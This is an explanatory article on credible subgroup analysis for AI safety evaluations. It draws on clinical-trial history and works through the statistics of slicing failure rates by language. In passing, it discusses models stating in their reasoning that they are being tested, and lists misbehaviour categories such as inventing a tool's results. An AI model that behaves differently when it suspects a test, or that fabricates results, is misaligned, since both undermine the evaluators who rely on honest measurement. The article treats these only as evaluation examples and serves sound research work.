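# Credible subgroup analysis for AI safety and interpretability evaluations

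## What subgroup analysis is and how it misleads

Subgroup analysis means dividing a study's results by some attribute of the people or cases in it, such as age or sex, and examining each part separately. It comes from medicine, especially the randomised controlled trial, in which researchers randomly assign patients to a treatment or a comparison such as a placebo, then compare the outcomes. The trial as a whole shows whether the treatment helps on average. Researchers add a subgroup analysis to learn whether it helps women as much as men, or old patients as much as young ones. When a treatment's effect really differs between groups, statisticians call this effect modification (also an interaction or a subgroup effect). Claims of effect modification are common. *Development of the Instrument to assess the Credibility of Effect Modification Analyses* (Schandelmaier, Briel and colleagues,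 2020), which presents the rating instrument ICEMAN, cites surveys in which 14% to 26% of trials and pooled analyses of trials drew attention to at least one.

The counterpart in AI is an evaluation split by language, topic or type of attack. An evaluator gives a system a set of test cases, a grader (a person, a program or another model) labels each response as safe or unsafe, and the evaluator reports a failure rate. A slice, which corresponds to a subgroup of patients, is a group of test cases that share an attribute fixed before the model answers. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026), a paper on leaderboards for language models, argues that overall scores often hide differences between topics and groups of users. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) treats the language slice, rather than the whole dataset, as the unit to audit, because a collection advertised as the work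 of native speakers may contain languages whose text was machine-translated and checked by one person.

In a clinical trial, every subgroup has its own untreated patients, so the researcher can compare the difference between treated and untreated women with the same difference in men. Most AI evaluations test a single system without a comparison, so the evaluator compares only the failure rates of different subgroups. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) follows the usual method of comparing each subgroup with all the remaining cases. A slice is weak if the system's true result there, and not only its observed one, is worse than elsewhere. An evaluation has the same structure as a trial when it compares two models, or one model with and without a safeguard. Whether the safeguard helps less in Swahili than in English is then a question about effect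 modification in the strict sense.

### The terms, on an invented evaluation

Suppose an evaluator sends a model 2,000 harmful prompts, 100 in each of 20 slices, and the grader marks 80 of the answers unsafe. One slice consists of prompts in language L, and 9 of its 100 answers are marked unsafe.

The proportion, a count divided by its total, is 4% overall and 9% in L. Its standard error measures how far it would typically fall from the true rate if the evaluator drew fresh prompts of the same kind. For a proportion p from n cases, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), or 0.4 percentage points overall and 2.9 in L. A 95% interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95 of every 100 repetitions. Wilson's formula, which suits small counts, gives intervals of 3.2% to 5.0% overall and 4.8% to 16.2% in L.

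The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if no real difference existed. A slice with a true failure rate of 4% would show 9 or more failures in 100 with probability 0.019. Researchers conventionally call a result "significant" when the p-value is below 0.05. Statistical power is the probability that a test detects a real difference of a given size. If L truly failed 8% of the time, twice the overall rate, and the evaluator flagged it only at 9 or more failures, the power would be only 41%.

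L's interval excludes 4%, and its p-value is well below the usual threshold. A heart-attack trial from the 1980s shows why these results are not enough to conclude that L is bad.

### Aspirin and the star signs

Between 1985 and 1987, the Second International Study of Infarct Survival (ISIS-2) enrolled 17,187 patients with suspected heart attacks in 417 hospitals. Half took aspirin for a month and half took a placebo. According to the trial's report, *Randomised Trial of Intravenous Streptokinase, Oral Aspirin, Both, or Neither* (1988), 9.4% of the aspirin patients died of vascular causes within five weeks, compared with 11.8% of the placebo patients (p < 0.00001).

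The report's best-known numbers came out of an argument with the journal. Rind's *Subgroups, Specialties, and Prior Hypotheses* recounts that reviewers and editors asked for many subgroup analyses, and the investigators insisted on adding one of their own, by astrological sign. Testing Treatments' *The perils and pitfalls of subgroup analysis* adds that the investigators wanted it in the first line of the table. According to Peto's *Current misconception 3* (2011), they calculated the effect of aspirin in each of the twelve signs, then combined the least promising ones. Collins and MacMahon (2001) give the resulting death rates.

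| Birth sign | Deaths on aspirin | Deaths on placebo |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Libra or Gemini | 150 (11.1%) | 147 (10.2%) |
| All other signs | 654 (9.0%) | 869 (12.1%) |
| All patients | 804 (9.4%) | 1,016 (11.8%) |

Aspirin seemed slightly harmful to patients born under Libra or Gemini and strikingly beneficial to everyone else. Peto notes that it apparently halved mortality among Capricorns. Nobody believes that star signs change how well aspirin works, but small numbers alone do not explain the result. The Libra and Gemini group had almost 300 deaths, far more than the number of failures in most slices of an AI evaluation. *Subgroup analysis in randomised controlled trials* (Rothwell, 2005) gives a p-value of about 0.01 for a direct test of the difference between the two groups. This low p-value does not make the result credible, because the investigators picked the two worst signs out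 of twelve after seeing the results. With twelve groups of equal size and a drug that works equally well in all of them, that choice alone typically yields a p-value of around 0.03.

Chance can produce a contrast without any search, too. *Three examples, one hypothetical and two real, of apparent "interactions"*, a table from the Early Breast Cancer Trialists' Collaborative Group, divides an imaginary trial by whether patients have an even or an odd birthday. Treatment appears to have almost no benefit in the even half, with 18 deaths in the treatment group and 22 in the control group, but appears to nearly halve deaths in the odd half, with 22 and 38. Chance alone would produce a contrast at least that large about one time in eight.

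ISIS-2 concluded that the best estimate of aspirin's effect for patients of any star sign is the result for all patients, not the result for that sign. But it allowed that the size of the effect may really vary between biological groups, even if its direction probably does not.

### Aspirin for men only

Ten years before ISIS-2, doctors had believed a subgroup result that looked credible. The Canadian Cooperative Study Group followed 585 patients with threatened stroke (brief attacks that often precede a full stroke) for an average of 26 months. According to the abstract of *A randomized trial of aspirin and sulfinpyrazone in threatened stroke* (1978), aspirin reduced stroke or death by 31% overall and by 48% among men (p < 0.005). The investigators saw no significant trend among women. A later report, *A randomized trial of aspirin and sulfinpyrazone in patients with threatened stroke*,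 described the benefit as restricted to males but acknowledged that critics had questioned the trial's subgroup analysis.

Hextrum and Bennett (2018) point out in *A Critical Examination of Subgroup Analyses* that only 179 of the 585 patients were women. Across the trial's four treatment groups, 85 people had a stroke and 42 died. With so few women and events, the women's result could hardly have reached significance even if aspirin helped them as much as it helped men. But people took the lack of a significant result as evidence that aspirin did not work in women. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved aspirin for this use in men only, and many doctors concluded that women should not have it.

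The FDA had some grounds for restricting the label to men. In *Internal Analgesic, Antipyretic, and Antirheumatic Drug Products for Over-The-Counter Human Use* (1998), the rule that changed the label, it explained that a second trial had also seemed to show a difference between the sexes. It acknowledged that both trials had included very few women and recorded few events. Later trials with larger shares of women, up to 42% in one, did not confirm the difference, and the agency replaced "men" with "patients" on the label twenty years after the Canadian trial. Collins and MacMahon call the restriction "a lethal error" that denied many women a life-saving treatment.

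Rothwell notes that trials have repeatedly found, usually wrongly, that treatments fail in women and in the elderly. He attributes this to the trials enrolling few people from either group. He cites simulations of trials in which the treatment truly worked overall, where testing each subgroup separately wrongly found no effect in 41% to 66% of subgroups. The same error can occur in AI evaluations when the rarest languages have the fewest prompts.

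### Twenty slices, and two ways to be wrong

The bad result in L has much the same problem as the star-sign table, because the probability of 0.019 applies to a single slice chosen in advance. If all 20 slices had a true failure rate of 4%, the probability that at least one would show 9 or more failures would be 1 − (1 − 0.019)^20, or about 32%. In 62% of such evaluations, the worst slice would show 8 or more failures, at least double its true rate. An evaluator who looks for the worst slice should therefore expect to find an alarming result even if no slice has a real weakness. Statisticians can correct for the number of comparisons, but before any correction, the observed 9% in L is compatible with either a real weakness or none.

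A false alarm is a report that a slice is weak when it isn't. The developer spends engineering time on a language that didn't need it, which leaves less for any slice that really is weak. Speakers of L may also be harmed. If the developer responds with a stricter filter or holds back the release in L, they get a worse product, or none, because of chance results on 100 prompts, just as women were harmed by a chance result in the aspirin story.

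The opposite error, false reassurance, is to report or imply that a system performs well on a slice when it performs poorly there or was barely tested. This hurts people who use the system in that slice and anyone its unsafe answers help to harm, usually after release and without their knowing that the evaluation missed them. The error is easy to make. A slice with a true failure rate of 8% would show 8 or fewer failures in 59% of evaluations, too few to trigger an alarm set at 9. In about one evaluation in eleven, it would show 4 or fewer and look no worse than average.

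Both errors are possible in *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?* (2026), an audit of a content-moderation system by language. The system wrongly flagged safe items most often when software could not confidently detect the language, at a rate about 8 points above English. That rate rests on 2 errors in 12 items, against 4 in 46 for English, and its 95% interval runs from 5% to 45%. The audit's power calculation indicates that a test would reliably detect a difference only if the true rate in the small group were around 45% to 50%. A report of bias against this group could therefore be a false alarm, but reporting only that the difference was "not significant" could give false reassurance. More data would settle the question, but the test set is a fixed public release that the auditors could not enlarge. Evaluators who write their own prompts can write more, whereas most clinical trial investigators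 cannot go back and recruit another thousand patients.

A subgroup analysis that finds nothing can still miss real differences. In *Measurement Under Selection*, Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026) looked for subgroups of questions with unusual error rates in Claude Haiku 4.5's answers to two public benchmarks. They tested 7 properties of 150 questions from the first benchmark and 41 properties of 115 questions from the second, and their procedure confirmed no subgroups. They then simulated audits of the same sizes with one real pattern planted in each. When the planted subgroup had an error rate 5 to 15 points higher than the rest, the procedure confirmed it less than 10% of the time. The confirmation rate reached 80% only at differences of roughly 36 points for the first benchmark and 46 for the second. They acknowledge that their audits cannot rule out real gaps of moderate size.

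### Whether to believe subgroup results at all

Some of the most experienced trialists have concluded that doctors mostly should not believe subgroup results. The debate article *Subgroup analyses in clinical trials*, subtitled "fun to look at - but don't believe them!", argues that the overall proportional effect, applied to a patient's own level of risk, will mislead doctors less often than the result for that patient's subgroup. It also warns that people can usually find a plausible explanation for a difference that chance produced, so having an explanation is little evidence that the difference is real. Peto argues that standard subgroup analyses are also too insensitive to find many of the differences that do exist. These trialists place the burden of proof on whoever claims a difference. Rind's example is that if a drug cuts deaths by 35% overall and by 34% in brown-eyed patients, nobody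 would demand a separate trial before giving it to people with blue eyes.

Rothwell replies that an average can hide harm to a subgroup. For example, carotid endarterectomy, an operation to clear a narrowed artery in the neck, is highly effective when the narrowing is 70% or more, modestly effective between 50% and 69%, and harmful below 50%. The sceptics observe that such reversals are very rare. Rothwell answers that this is true mainly of reversals nobody predicted, and that treatments with no serious risks cannot produce a reversal at all, so the rarity is much less reassuring. He compares treating everyone by the average to a court that sentences every defendant because most people the police charge are guilty. He answers the slogan "subgroups kill people" by arguing that neglecting subgroup analysis "has very probably killed more people", because without it doctors withhold good treatments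 from groups they merely suspect will not benefit. Elderly patients, for example, went without statins for years until a subgroup analysis in a large trial showed that the drugs worked for them.

The sceptics' arithmetic applies fully to AI evaluations, as the 32% shows. Their default of assuming that each subgroup matches the average applies less well. It relies on the expectation that a drug that helps one patient will help most others, even if by a different amount, and it is plainly right for subgroups defined by star sign or eye colour. A model's safety in one language is a weaker guide to its safety in another if the safety data for the two differ greatly in quality, as *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* warns they can. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) cautions that small or poorly described groups may bear harms that random evaluation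 rarely detects. An evaluator who assumed that every thinly tested language matched the average would be making a much bolder assumption than Rind's doctor.

The two camps disagree less than their slogans suggest. Rothwell wants few subgroup analyses, each justified in advance with its expected direction recorded, and he treats anything discovered afterwards as unreliable until someone replicates it. Peto would take a single prespecified analysis of this kind "somewhat more seriously" than the rest. His example is the timing of clot-dissolving drugs after a heart attack. Investigators expected earlier treatment to work better, and some wrote the comparison into their protocols before they had results.

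## Stating the claim and fixing the slices before the run

An evaluator who calls a model "weak in language L" may mean that its failure rate in L is high, that the rate is higher in L than in other languages, or that a new model or safeguard improves performance in L less than in other languages. Any of these claims can be true while the other two are false, and each needs different data.

To show that the failure rate in L is high, the evaluator needs only prompts in L and a limit that the developer set beforehand. Suppose the limit is a true failure rate of 5%. In the invented evaluation, L's interval of 4.8% to 16.2% suggests that its rate is above the limit but doesn't quite establish it. The other 19 slices don't affect this comparison, so L would still exceed the limit if the model failed 9% of the time on everything.

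To show that L is worse than the rest, the evaluator also needs the same system's results on the rest. Here, L had 9 failures in 100 (9.0%), compared with 71 in 1,900 (3.7%) for the rest. Such a gap does not show that L is dangerous, since the worst slice of a very safe model may still be safe enough to release.

To show that a safeguard helps L less than the rest, the evaluator needs four failure rates, for L and for the rest, each with and without the safeguard. Only this claim is about effect modification in the strict sense. The invented evaluation covers a single system, so it provides no evidence about this claim.

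The claim about a safeguard also depends on the scale. Suppose the safeguard cuts failures from 8% to 4% in L and from 4% to 2% elsewhere. It halves failures in both places, so there is no effect modification on a ratio scale, but the reduction in percentage points is twice as large in L. *Instrument for the Credibility of Effect Modification Analyses (ICEMAN)* (Schandelmaier, Briel and colleagues, 2020), the manual for a rating instrument, gives a medical example. A lifestyle programme reduced the risk of diabetes by a similar proportion in patients at low and high risk, but the absolute reduction was much larger in those at high risk. The manual therefore requires users to name one outcome and one scale before they rate anything. Percentage points suit a developer who wants to know how many failures a safeguard prevents, while ratios are better for checking whether it works equally well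 on each slice. An evaluator who chooses the scale after seeing the results has two chances to find a difference between slices.

### Slices that depend on the model's own behaviour

ICEMAN applies to patient attributes that researchers measured before or at randomisation. Its manual explains why with a trial of intensive insulin treatment in intensive care. Among patients who stayed in the unit for less than three days, more died on intensive insulin than on conventional treatment, while fewer did among those who stayed longer. But intensive insulin also shortened stays, so a patient on conventional treatment had to be healthier at the outset than a patient on intensive insulin to leave within three days. The control group in the short-stay comparison was therefore healthier from the start, and Schandelmaier and colleagues conclude that this imbalance likely created the differences in mortality.

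The slice "Conversations in which the model said it was being tested" has the same fault. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) counted how often such statements appeared in the reasoning of OpenAI's models during ordinary use. The rate was 10.3 per 100,000 turns for GPT-5.2 and 2.2 for its successor, GPT-5.4. A comparison of the two models "when they think they are being tested" would therefore use different groups of conversations, with a much smaller group for GPT-5.4.

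A made-up case shows how much harm this can do. Two models answer the same 1,000 prompts and fail on exactly the same 46:

- 50 prompts are blatantly artificial, and neither model fails on any.
- 150 are subtly artificial, and both models fail on 6.
- 800 look real, and both models fail on 40.

The old model says it is being tested in its answers to all 200 artificial prompts, while the new model says so only for the 50 blatant ones. Among answers that mention a test, the failure rate falls from 3% (6 of 200) to zero (0 of 50). Among the rest, it falls from 5% (40 of 800) to 4.8% (46 of 950). The new model looks safer in both slices, although both models fail on the same 46 prompts.

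To avoid this, the evaluator can have someone rate how artificial each prompt looks, before the run, and slice by that rating. The evaluator can then treat the model's stated suspicion as an outcome, as Williams and colleagues do.

An attribute is suitable for defining subgroups only if the model could not have influenced it, and the date of measurement matters only for that reason. ICEMAN allows researchers to record age and sex late because treatment cannot change them. Similarly, software may label the language of a prompt after the run, provided it reads only the prompt. The language and length of the reply are unsuitable, as is whether the model refused or used a tool. In a long conversation, a user's fifth message depends on the model's first four replies, so the model partly determines the topic of the whole conversation, though not the topic of the opening message. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation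 and elaboration*, the guideline for writing trial protocols, likewise advises against defining subgroups by anything measured after randomisation.

### What to write down

Prespecification means writing down the slices, the expected direction and the analysis before seeing results. For the invented evaluation, a usable plan could be as short as this:

| Item | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Slices | Twenty, listed by name; L means that the prompt is in language L |
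| Expected direction and reason | More failures in L, because most of its safety training data is machine-translated |
| Outcome | Share of answers that the grader labels unsafe, with the grader's version and instructions attached |
| Scale | Difference in percentage points |
| Comparisons | Twenty, each slice against all the others |
| Analysis | The test, the correction for twenty comparisons, the number of prompts, and the handling of refusals and unreadable answers |

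Evaluators are most likely to leave out the direction of the predicted difference. Under ICEMAN, a hypothesis that an effect will vary by age, but not in which direction, is "probably not much better than having no prior hypothesis at all". The manual's example is the Canadian aspirin trial, whose investigators may have planned to look at sex but had not predicted that men would benefit more. A wrong prediction counts against a finding. In a trial of two drugs for septic shock, the investigators expected vasopressin to do better in the more severe cases, but it seemed to do better in the less severe ones. They could no doubt have explained that result afterwards too, so the plan should state the reason for the prediction as well as its direction.

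Reviewers who support the US Preventive Services Task Force, which advises on preventive care, have a practical method for choosing the slices. As *An approach to addressing subpopulation considerations in systematic reviews* (Whitlock, Eder and colleagues, 2017) describes, they search the literature, interview two to four experts, and fill in a table with each candidate group's importance, the reason for it and the proposed analysis. For a review of aspirin and heart disease, they gave age and sex the highest priority. They entered the importance of race and ethnicity as unknown for lack of evidence, and planned to report any data they found and list the gap for future research. An evaluator could treat a language that nobody has tested properly the same way.

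Prespecification is worth little if nobody can check it. *A systematic review of comparisons between protocols or registrations and full reports* cites a study of 515 trials in which about a third of published statements that a subgroup was prespecified had no support in the protocol. Many of the plans that do exist lack detail. *Evaluation of Planned Subgroup Analysis in Protocols of Randomized Clinical Trials* (Taji Heravi, Gryaznov and colleagues, 2021) cites an earlier finding that almost 30% of protocols from 2000 to 2003 planned a subgroup analysis, but most of those lacked essentials such as definitions, reasons, hypotheses or methods. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a reporting template for AI evaluations, includes questions on whether a public, timestamped plan came before the evaluation and how the report will break down its results.

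A registration timestamp is weaker evidence in AI than in medicine. A medical trial takes years, so a protocol registered before the first patient enrols precedes the results. But an evaluator can run a whole AI test in an afternoon, adjust the prompts, run it again and then register the version that worked. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) therefore includes a template in which researchers disclose how many versions of a prompt they tried, which models they tried them on, and whether early results shaped the hypotheses. Readers need to know if researchers tried fifteen versions, even though doing so isn't misconduct. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) is a good example. It reports discarding a pilot that only checked the software, and acknowledges that separate exploratory probes, with 50 cases per condition, informed its hypotheses and made the main results less of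 a true prediction.

A stronger safeguard is to register a plan for a model that does not exist yet. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) tried its protocol on 14 existing models. On 25 March 2026 it registered the datasets, 11 configurations, the sampling settings, the rules for reading and excluding outputs, and the thresholds. It then applied this plan to six models released later, treating only the first as a confirmatory test. A developer that evaluates every new release could do this routinely, using the slices that looked weak in the last model as the hypotheses for the next.

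Researchers also sometimes depart from their plans, and when they do, they should publish the differences. *IatroBench* (2026), a preregistered benchmark of what language models leave out of clinical answers, lists its departures in a table. The plan was to give every response in the main run a structured evaluation and to exclude pilot data. But only 245 of the 3,600 main-run responses received a structured evaluation, and 540 of the 785 scores came from a pilot. Because the table discloses this large departure, readers can discount the affected results.

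### A preregistered forecast at OpenAI

The study by Williams and colleagues, all at OpenAI, shows the uses and limits of a registered plan in a safety evaluation. They took real conversations between users and an earlier model, removed identifying details, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the unreleased model write the next reply. Graders built on GPT-5 labelled the replies, and the team used the failure rates to forecast how often the new model would misbehave after release. They later checked the forecasts by running the same graders on about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4.

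The 20 categories the study tracked are kinds of misbehaviour: 11 kinds of disallowed content, such as harassment or help with violent crime, and 9 others, mostly forms of dishonesty such as inventing a tool's results. In the language of trials, these are outcomes, not slices like those in the invented evaluation. The study did not test whether the model behaved worse for some users or languages. The design would suit that question well, because the earlier part of each conversation stays fixed, so the language and topic are settled before the new model writes anything.

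Williams and colleagues registered the categories, a forecast for each, the measurement window (days 7 to 21 after release), the scoring rule, the statistical tests and three hypotheses:

- The forecasts would beat the simple assumption that each rate stays where it was for the previous model.
- They would beat estimates from OpenAI's existing test set of difficult prompts.
- No new kind of misbehaviour would occur in more than about 3 of every 100,000 conversations.

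The team registered on 6 March 2026, before the release. On 20 April, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes, they filed new forecasts from an improved simulation. After seeing the outcomes, they found and corrected two errors in the figures for the rival methods, and both corrections made their own method look worse.

The first hypothesis failed (p = 0.66). An audit of the real conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour, as the third hypothesis predicted, but that conclusion assumes the audit would catch anything that appeared at least ten times. For the second hypothesis, the p-value was 0.13 with the original forecasts, 0.006 with the April ones and 0.047 after the corrections. The researchers decline to call the last result confirmatory, although it is below 0.05, and without the record readers would have seen only that result.

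One of the paper's more favourable results lies outside the three hypotheses. The simulation was closer than the no-change assumption in 8 of the 11 categories whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. This split has the same fault as the insulin example, because nobody could know which categories belonged in which group until after the release. It also favours the simulation by construction, since an assumption of no change is bound to do badly where the change was large. The paper rightly presents these counts as only descriptive.

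### Which slices deserve a test

Testing twenty slices risks false positives even if all twenty were written down in advance. In *Three simple rules to ensure reasonably credible subgroup analyses*, Burke, Sussman and colleagues (2015) propose that a trial should formally test a subgroup only if earlier evidence and theory put the probability of a real difference at 20% or more, and preferably above 50%. They would rarely allow more than one or two such tests per trial.

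They reason as a doctor does about a diagnostic test, with Bayes's rule:

odds that a significant result is real = (power ÷ significance threshold) × prior odds

With 80% power and a significance threshold of 5%, a significant result multiplies by 16 the odds that the effect is real. A prior of 20% means odds of 1 to 4, which become 4 to 1, so 80% of significant results are real. But Burke and colleagues put the power of most subgroup tests closer to 20%. A significant result then multiplies the odds by only 4, and the prior has to be 50% for 80% of significant results to be real. They estimate that the average published subgroup analysis starts from a prior of about 5% at best, because only 7% of some 1,200 analyses in leading journals were positive, when chance alone would produce about 5%. At that prior and 20% power, they calculate that five in six significant results are false.

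They somewhat overstate the case against multiple tests. They calculate that, with a 20% prior and 80% power, the chance that a positive finding is real drops from 80% to 38% when a trial makes ten comparisons. But their formula gives all ten tests a single shared chance of being right. If each of ten slices had its own 20% chance of being weak, four in five significant results would still be real on average, although the chance of at least one false alarm would be about one in three.

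The same arithmetic works for L. Suppose L's true failure rate is either 4% or, if L is weak, 8%. The probability of 9 or more failures, as given earlier, is 0.019 at the 4% rate and 0.41 at the 8% rate, so such a result multiplies the odds that L is weak by about 22. If the evaluator had given L a 20% chance of being weak, that chance rises to 84%. A 5% chance would rise to 53%, and a 1% chance to 18%. Knowing that L's safety data was machine-translated therefore matters about as much as the test result does.

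The 20% minimum does not suit safety work as a rule for which slices to examine. A failure can be disastrous even in a slice that is unlikely to be weak, such as requests for help with biological weapons in a language with few speakers. Burke and colleagues call their 80% standard arbitrary and say it should vary with context. If missing a weak slice is ten times as bad as checking a sound one, a check is worthwhile whenever the chance of weakness is above 1 in 11, so the 18% chance above would justify one. Checking L means writing a few hundred more prompts. Holding back the release in L because of a false alarm would do far more harm, so a developer should want a much higher chance of weakness before doing that.

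The rule works better for deciding how to label a result. An evaluator can name as formal hypotheses the one or two slices backed by strong prior reasons, run all twenty, and label the other eighteen exploratory. Burke and colleagues accept exploratory analyses on similar terms. Their example is BARI, a heart trial that suggested diabetics do better with bypass surgery than with a procedure through a catheter. Nobody had much reason to expect this, but later evidence on balance supports it. They advise doctors to ignore exploratory findings until other studies confirm them. An evaluator who can test a finding on fresh prompts has less reason to ignore it or to act on it before testing it.

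### How many prompts a slice needs

To detect a true failure rate p₁ in a slice when the rate elsewhere is a known p₀, the evaluator needs approximately

n = [(1.96 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁))) ÷ (p₁ − p₀)]²

prompts in that slice. The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance threshold and the 0.84 from a power of 80%. For 8% against 4%, the formula gives 234. The Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, replaces 1.96 with 3.02 for twenty slices and raises the number to about 420. The table adds three other cases, calculated in the same way.

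| Difference to detect, with 80% power | Prompts needed |
| --- | --- |
| 8% in the slice, known 4% elsewhere | 234 |
| The same, corrected for twenty slices | about 420 |
| 6% in the slice, known 4% elsewhere | about 850 |
| 8% in one slice, 4% in another of equal size | about 550 in each |
| Safeguard cuts failures from 4% to 2% elsewhere but does nothing in the slice | about 1,500 with the safeguard and 1,500 without |

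With 100 prompts per slice, the formula gives a power of about 52%, so about half the time the invented evaluation would miss a slice that fails twice as often as the rest. The 41% given earlier is lower because failures come in whole numbers, and the evaluator had to set the alarm at 9 failures to keep false alarms rare enough. For the same reason, an exact test needs somewhat more than 234 prompts. After a Bonferroni correction, the power with 100 prompts is only about 24%. Testing all twenty slices properly with that correction would take about 8,400 prompts instead of 2,000. The prompts must all be different, because five answers to each of 100 prompts carry less information than one answer to each of 500.

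The last row of the table is so much larger because it concerns effect modification. Suppose an evaluator splits N prompts evenly across two versions of a model and two slices, and individual results have a standard deviation of σ. The overall effect is the difference between two averages of N/2 prompts each, so its standard error is 2σ/√N. The interaction, meaning the difference between the effects in the two slices, involves four averages of N/4 prompts each, so its standard error is 4σ/√N. Halving a standard error takes four times the data, so detecting an interaction as large as the overall effect takes four times the sample. Brookes, Whitely and colleagues (2004), in *Subgroup analyses in randomized trials*, found by simulation that a trial with 80% power for its overall effect has only 29% power for an interaction of that size.

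Andrew Gelman argues in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2018) that quadrupling the sample is usually not enough, because most interactions are smaller than the overall effect. An interaction half as large as the overall effect has twice the standard error, so the ratio of the effect to its standard error is a quarter as large, and the study needs 4² = 16 times the sample. A study with 80% power for the overall effect would have only 10% power for this interaction, and its statistically significant estimates would overstate the interaction more than threefold on average. Brookes, Whitley and colleagues estimate in *Subgroup analyses in randomised controlled trials* (2001) that interactions smaller than a fifth of the overall effect need at least 100 times the sample.

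The multiple of 16 assumes that the interaction is half as large as the average effect, which Gelman explains in a follow-up with the same title (2023). If a treatment has an average effect of 20, an interaction half that size means effects of 25 in one group and 15 in the other. With effects of 30 and 10, the interaction equals the average effect and the multiple is 4. With effects of 40 and 0, estimating the interaction takes no more data than estimating the average effect. Several readers objected that interactions need not be half the size of main effects, and Gelman agreed that this is only a starting point. For AI safeguards, the assumption may often be too pessimistic, because a filter trained only on English could plausibly have no effect in L, as in the example of 40 and 0.

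These multiples assume two slices of equal size. *Impact of misspecifying the distribution of a prognostic factor on power* (Reichmann, LaValley and colleagues, 2013) gives the variance of the interaction as 4σ²/(p(1 − p)N) when a share p of the cases belongs to one group. A safeguard that works everywhere except in L has an interaction about as large as its overall effect. Because L holds only 5% of the prompts, detecting that interaction takes about 21 times the sample needed to detect the overall effect, instead of 4 times.

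Trial investigators can fix the share of each group by quota, but Reichmann and colleagues note that this may mean turning patients away and finishing late. An evaluator can just write more prompts in L. If L makes up half of the test set, the interaction again needs four times as many prompts as the overall effect. The evaluator then weights L back to its normal share when calculating the overall failure rate. Running both versions of the model on the same prompts reduces the number needed for both the interaction and the overall effect, because much of the variation in difficulty between prompts cancels out, but the ratio is still four.

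## Testing whether a slice differs from the rest

Suppose the evaluator also runs the 2,000 prompts on the model's predecessor. The old model fails on 10 of the 100 prompts in L and 190 of the 1,900 others, or 10% of each group. The new model fails on 9 prompts in L and 71 of the others. Testing the change separately in each group gives a p-value of 0.81 in L and far below 0.001 elsewhere. These two results don't justify reporting that the new model is safer everywhere except in L.

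That would repeat the mistake doctors made about aspirin in women, because L has too few prompts for a test of L alone to detect an improvement reliably. Even if failures in L had fallen from 10 to 4, about the same improvement as elsewhere, the p-value in L would have been about 0.10.

Gelman and Stern state the general point in the title of their 2006 paper, *The Difference Between “Significant” and “Not Significant” is not Itself Statistically Significant*. In a blog post of nearly the same name, Gelman compares two experiments with estimated effects of 25 and 10, each with a standard error of 10. The first is significant and the second is not. But the difference between them is 15, with a standard error of √(10² + 10²) = 14, so chance could easily produce it. In *It’s not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019), he shows that even when two identical experiments give p-values of 0.2 and 0.005,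 their estimates are only about 1.1 standard errors apart.

The mistake is common in medicine. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the guideline for reporting trials, cites a survey in which 35 of 50 trial reports included subgroup analyses, and only 42% of those tested the difference between subgroups. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration* warns against a related shortcut, checking whether the subgroups' confidence intervals overlap. Two estimates with equal standard errors differ significantly once they are 2.8 standard errors apart, but their 95% intervals overlap until they are 3.9 apart. Intervals that don't overlap are therefore good evidence of a difference, but an overlap doesn't show whether the subgroups differ.

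### The interaction test

An interaction test compares the two changes directly. For failures, the usual measure is the odds ratio. The odds of failure are the number of failures divided by the number of successes, and the odds ratio divides the new model's odds by the old model's:

- In L: (9/91) ÷ (10/90) = 0.89
- Elsewhere: (71/1,829) ÷ (190/1,710) = 0.35

The new model cut the odds of failure by 11% in L and by 65% elsewhere. The ratio of these two odds ratios is 2.55, and it would be 1 if the change had been the same in both. Its logarithm is 0.935, with a standard error of

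√(1/10 + 1/90 + 1/9 + 1/91 + 1/190 + 1/1,710 + 1/71 + 1/1,829) = 0.50

The estimate is 1.86 standard errors from zero, which gives p = 0.06 and a 95% interval of 0.95 to 6.8 for the ratio. The first four terms, all from L, make up 92% of the variance, so more prompts in other languages would barely narrow the interval.

That interval is more informative than the p-value, which is why CONSORT recommends that trialists report the estimated difference with its interval. The data are compatible with an upgrade that worked as well in L as elsewhere, did nothing there, or made things worse. Trialists disagree about how to treat a p-value like 0.06. According to *The hazards of chasing subgroups in neutral stroke trials*, the usual threshold for interaction tests was 0.05, but some researchers now use 0.10 because these tests so often miss real differences. An evaluator who applied 0.10 to each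 of twenty slices that don't truly differ from the rest would get two false alarms on average.

The evidence is stronger for the simpler claim that the new model does worse in L than elsewhere. Its odds of failure are also 2.55 times as high in L, because the old model's odds happened to be equal in the two groups. This comparison leaves out the uncertainty in the old model's results, so the p-value is lower, at about 0.01, or 0.016 by Fisher's exact test, which is better suited to small counts. An evaluator could reasonably report some evidence that the new model does worse in L, but only a hint that the upgrade helped less there.

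### Why the scale matters

The result is different when the change is measured in percentage points. The failure rate fell by 1.0 point in L and by 6.3 points elsewhere. The difference between these two drops is 5.3 points, with a standard error of 4.2 points (p = 0.21).

| Scale | Change in L | Change elsewhere | Contrast (95% interval) | p |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Odds ratio | 0.89 | 0.35 | 2.55 (0.95 to 6.8) | 0.06 |
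| Ratio of failure rates | 0.90 | 0.37 | 2.41 (0.98 to 5.9) | 0.055 |
| Percentage points | −1.0 | −6.3 | 5.3 (−3.0 to 13.5) | 0.21 |
| Ratio of safe-answer rates | 1.01 | 1.07 | 0.95 (0.86 to 1.04) | 0.23 |

The second and fourth rows use the same data and differ only in whether the evaluator counts unsafe or safe answers. The odds ratio does not have this problem, since counting safe answers instead of unsafe ones only changes it to its reciprocal.

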